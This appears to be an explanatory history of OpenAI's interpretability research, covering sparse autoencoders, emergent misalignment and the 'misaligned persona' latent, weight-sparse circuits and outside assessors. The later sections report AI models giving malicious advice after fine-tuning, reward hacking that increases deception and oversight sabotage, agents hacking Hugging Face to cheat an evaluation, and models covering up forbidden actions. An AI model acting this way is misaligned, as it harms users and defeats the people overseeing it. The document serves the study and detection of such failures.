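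Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that a full map of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

### Are the latents any good?

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful latents. An autoencoder of unlimited size with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but those latents wouldn't explain anything. Gao and colleagues therefore used four other measures.

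The first, downstream loss, measures how well the language model predicts text when its real activations are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. With the 16-million-latent autoencoder in place, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The main limit of the result is that the autoencoder misses parts of GPT-4's activations that clearly affect its predictions. An older metric gives the same autoencoder 98.2%, but it uses a very weak baseline, deleting the residual stream entirely.

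The second measure tests whether the autoencoder finds features that researchers expect to exist. The team collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether text is in a given language or whether a person is a politician, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each answer. Larger autoencoders generally did better. But the researchers chose the tasks, and the model may not use the categories they assumed.

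For the third measure, the researchers tried to explain latents with simple text patterns, such as a particular phrase with one word left open. After their experience with the "don't stop" neuron, they checked both precision and recall. GPT-4 could have written richer explanations, but using it to check precision was too expensive. One latent's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, but another's had only 0.06 and 0.05, so the method failed to explain some latents.

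The fourth measure is how many of the model's possible next words change when researchers switch off one latent. In GPT-2 small, switching off a latent had an effect equivalent to changing 10–14% of the possible outputs, compared with about 60% for a single entry of the residual stream. This is some of the better evidence that latents are meaningful units, because it measures their effects on the model's output, and training did not reward narrow effects.

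In GPT-4, the team found a latent for phrases about people and things being flawed, some that responded to the same concept in several languages, and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. In GPT-2 small, holding a profanity latent at a negative value made the model swear much less, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt. But many GPT-4 latents had no clear pattern, or also activated on text unrelated to their apparent meaning. The team used passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to show some of GPT-4's more interesting behaviour.

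### Who did the work

The paper ends with an unusually detailed list of contributions. Gao, the primary contributor, wrote the training code, ran most of the experiments on size and design, and devised the 61-task measure. Tom Dupré la Tour studied how the L1 penalty shrinks activations, trained the competing designs, and helped refine the scaling formulas. Henk Tillman worked on the text-pattern explanations and looked for interesting latents.

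Gao did the largest share of the research. Wu managed the core researchers, measured the effects of switching latents off, and built the website for browsing them. Leike and Sutskever are listed as leaders of Superalignment as a whole.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

OpenAI hoped that its features would soon help to monitor and steer models. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a test of one such use, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. On kinds of request missing from the training examples, classifiers built on a few SAE latents did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's activations. The team then made SAEs a lower priority, as part of the move towards practical problems that Nanda, Engels and colleagues described later that year.

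One likely reason is that an autoencoder throws away part of the activations, as the 10% figure for GPT-4 suggests, while a probe can use all of them. Probes also take far less compute to train.

But a probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. An autoencoder learns its latents without labels and can reveal features nobody had thought of. DeepMind's results are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a known problem when good examples are available, but much weaker evidence against using them to explore an unfamiliar model.

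Neurons may be an alternative to SAE latents for exploration too. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are about as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they note that applying a learned basis throughout a model's training takes extra computing power. But they acknowledge earlier evidence that individual neurons are usually harder to interpret than latents.

### The end of Superalignment

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved Superalignment. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The SAE paper came out on June 6, and Willison noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that two of its nine authors, Sutskever and Leike, had left within the previous month. Gao and colleagues thanked David Farhi, another OpenAI researcher, for supporting their work after the two left.

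Wu left within the next three months. On August 26, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) listed Wu and Steven Bills among the recent departures. Goldman's source, the former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the long-term risks of AI remained. Kokotajlo suspected that many had left because they thought OpenAI was close to building AI as capable as people and was unprepared for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. It is unclear exactly when or why Wu left, or where he went next.

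In December 2024, Atkinson and Feucht's class notes *Automated Interpretability* called OpenAI's interpretability team "departed but not forgotten". That was an exaggeration, since Gao and Mossing were still there.

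## OpenAI's interpretability team since mid-2024

MIT Technology Review identified Dan Mossing as the leader of OpenAI's interpretability team in a June 2025 article about the team's research. Mossing probably took over after Wu left in the summer of 2024, but the exact date is unclear.

Mossing, a former neuroscientist, is most interested in "simple, practical interpretability approaches that are targeted at making models safer", according to *Dan Mossing*, an undated profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His team has more often started from a particular kind of bad behaviour and looked for its cause, whereas Clarity tried to understand one network as fully as possible. Gao has continued with more ambitious work, though.

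It is unclear whether Mossing still leads the team, as there seems to be no public information on who runs it now. OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which followed a story in Wired. Mia Glaese heads the merged organisation as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over his job. Glaese's organisation probably includes interpretability, since it covers both safety and research.

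### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

The team's best-known paper under Mossing is about fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

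In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues first showed that the effect was not specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested each copy with 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

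OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on every kind of wrong advice tested made it misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct advice did not. After fine-tuning on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests were affected about as much, so a lack of safety training doesn't explain the result.

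The researchers also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by rewarding it for wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training was strengthening something the model had already learned. The model's written reasoning supported this, since it sometimes included references to playing a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

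These results depend heavily on artificial data. When the researchers used human-written answers, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, though it did increase deception and attempts to sabotage oversight.

### The misaligned persona latent

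To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o. They used text from the model's original training because they expected the important features to have formed during that stage.

They ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. A latent can become more active without influencing what the model writes, so they tested the top 1,000 by steering. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see if this caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see if this reduced the misalignment.

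The latent with the most control over misalignment was tenth in the ranking. The passages that activated it most were quotations from morally dubious characters, including a war criminal and a schemer in fan fiction. In the version of GPT-4o used for ChatGPT, it was most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that asked the model to take on an abnormal persona. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" or "misaligned persona" latent.

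Adding this direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Subtracting it almost completely removed misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but removed less from the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering hard enough to cause misalignment also made some answers become incoherent or end abruptly. In a footnote, OpenAI called the method a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning.

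Steering in both directions is good evidence that the latent helps cause misalignment. The evidence that it represents a persona is weaker. That label comes mainly from reading the passages that activate the latent most, which can mislead even when they look consistent. The jailbreaks and o3-mini's comments about its role make the label more plausible.

The latent could also serve as a warning sign. The rise in its activation distinguished the misaligned models in the study from the others, and sometimes revealed a problem before tests of the models' answers did. An early warning is more useful than an explanation after the failure, though the researchers already knew which failure they were looking for.

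The misalignment was easy to reverse. When the team fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on secure code instead, its misalignment score was 0% after 30 training steps, which used 120 examples (200 in the paper's summary). Harmless data on unrelated subjects could also restore alignment. This repair doesn't require interpretability once someone knows that a model is misaligned, but a score of 0% on 44 prompts can't show that the model has returned to its original state.

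In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour looked at the latents whose activation had fallen most. Several were related to giving advice or answering questions. The one with the largest drop normally activates most strongly at the marker that begins each assistant message. Restoring its activation by steering brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

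Suppressing such latents in the original model caused only limited misalignment. Dupré la Tour concluded that these latents protect against misalignment, while the misaligned persona latents drive it. Bad advice therefore seems to strengthen a harmful character and weaken the helpful one that OpenAI trained the model to play.

### Finding causes in a single model

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning has two drawbacks. The latents that change most aren't necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour, and steering with all two million would take too much compute, so the most important latents might never be tested. The method also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

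In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025) replaced the comparison with a method that needs only one model, provided it misbehaves some of the time. They gave the model the same prompt repeatedly until they had one completion that showed the bad behaviour and one that didn't. Then they estimated how much each latent had contributed to each completion.

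The direct way to measure this is to reset one latent to its average level and see how much less likely the completion becomes. That takes a separate run of the model for every latent. Attribution estimates the result for all of them from the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each activation. The score for latent i at token t of the prompt is

δ_i,t = −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

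Here a_t is the list of activations at that token, ā is the average over many prompts, and d_i is the latent's direction in the decoder. The gradient, g_t, measures how the completion's loss changes with the activations. A lower loss means a more likely completion.

Suppose the gradient of the loss along a latent's direction is −0.3 for the bad completion, and the activation in that direction is 2 above average. The score is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so resetting the latent to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the bad completion less likely. If the gradient for the good completion is +0.1, its score is −0.2, and the difference between the two scores is 0.8. A latent with a gradient of −1 could have caused the bad completion, but if its activation is average, it scores 0 because it wasn't unusually active.

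The researchers averaged these differences over the tokens in each prompt and over many pairs. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the latent's actual and average levels, so they tested the 100 highest-scoring latents by steering.

They did this for two models, using 35 pairs of completions for one fine-tuned on bad health advice and 148 for one that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution had a larger average effect on the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation, and more of them could increase or reduce it.

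The same latent ranked first for both problems. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than steering with any other latent on either list. It activated most strongly on long, emotional political arguments, and steering with it produced aggressive, extreme text. Dupré la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature.

This result complicates the persona explanation. A latent for heated argument is different from a latent for villains' speech, even if both make a model's answers more hostile. The two studies may have used different models, so both explanations could be right. But "persona" may just be a convenient name for a looser group of features related to extreme or hostile language.

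Attribution still requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it can help explain known failures but won't find kinds of failure that nobody has thought to look for.

### Training models to have simpler circuits

Gao worked on a more basic problem, which is that the connections between a model's features may be too numerous to follow even after an SAE has separated the features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, including Mossing, trained small transformers (the kind of network behind almost all modern language models) whose circuits were simpler from the start.

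The researchers trained these models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, and the model could not easily spread one computation across hundreds of neurons.

To find a circuit, the researchers chose a simple task and removed as much of the model as they could without stopping it from doing the task. They replaced each removed part's activation with its average, so that the part no longer carried information about the particular input.

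One task was to close a piece of quoted text correctly. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another shows which kind it is, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's value from there to the current position.
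3. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double quotation mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

One example is the unfinished line `name = 'Ada`. In a simplified version, the detector is 1 at the opening mark and 0 everywhere else, and the other neuron is −1 at the opening mark. The attention head ignores the letters of the name and copies the −1 to the end of the line, so the model predicts a single quotation mark.

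The circuit uses two neurons, five entries of the residual stream and one attention head. It can do the task with the rest of the model removed, and the model fails without it. Cammarata and colleagues approached this standard of evidence when they built a curve circuit by hand, but this circuit is from a language model and uses the original weights.

Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested inside other lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list dilutes the average, so the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did.

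Across the team's tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. But sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to match an ordinary model's ability. Gao thought they were at most about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Making models larger improved the trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

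An SAE avoids this drawback but misses part of the model's activations. A circuit in a weight-sparse model has no such gap because it consists of the model's own parts, but it explains a model that nobody would use for real work. Gao and colleagues reported preliminary results from an attempt to combine the two approaches, in which they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and translated activations between them.

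Cammarata later argued that ordinary neurons are mostly clean. If that is right, there is less reason to accept the large drawbacks of weight-sparse training, but there is still some, because the method also reduces the number of connections.

### OpenAI's dealings with Goodfire

In 2026 OpenAI began looking for outside help, after its AI systems had caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer. In July, for example, hundreds of its agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to learn how to cheat on an evaluation, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026).

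As OpenAI's staff tried to understand the breaches, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI explored buying the startup for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another arrangement.

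The Information also reported that Altman was interested in Cammarata's work. His interest may have been practical, because OpenAI wouldn't have to train a huge SAE for every new model if neurons are already easy to interpret. Goodfire had also built probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its developers intended. Reward hacking is similar to the problem behind the Hugging Face attack.

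OpenAI and Goodfire settled on a smaller arrangement. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations whose researchers would work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will examine the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, find the causes of problems and improve alignment.

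Assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These can include copies of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. It is unclear which of these Goodfire will get.

The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire may have the same protection, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Apollo has committed to two reports, while Goodfire has promised only to publish "learnings and findings" as the work progresses.

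Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help with interpretability but thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. That seems fair. Goodfire may well find serious problems, but the public will depend on it to report them, and OpenAI, its client, recently wanted to buy it.

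### Similar changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI's main rivals have also moved towards practical uses of interpretability. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on December 1, 2025, the same day Dupré la Tour and Mossing published their attribution method. Nanda and colleagues wanted to work directly on problems that matter for making very advanced AI go well, choosing those where interpretability researchers have an advantage. Their disappointing results with SAEs had shown the need to measure progress with experiments.

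Anthropic's reasons, published a year later, have more to do with changes in the models. Lindsey writes that the company's researchers now need interpretability to investigate incidents, including AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on establishing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. It helped OpenAI's researchers spot the "bad boy persona" in 2025, though they warned that this might not last. By December 2026, Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to monitor models' activations directly.
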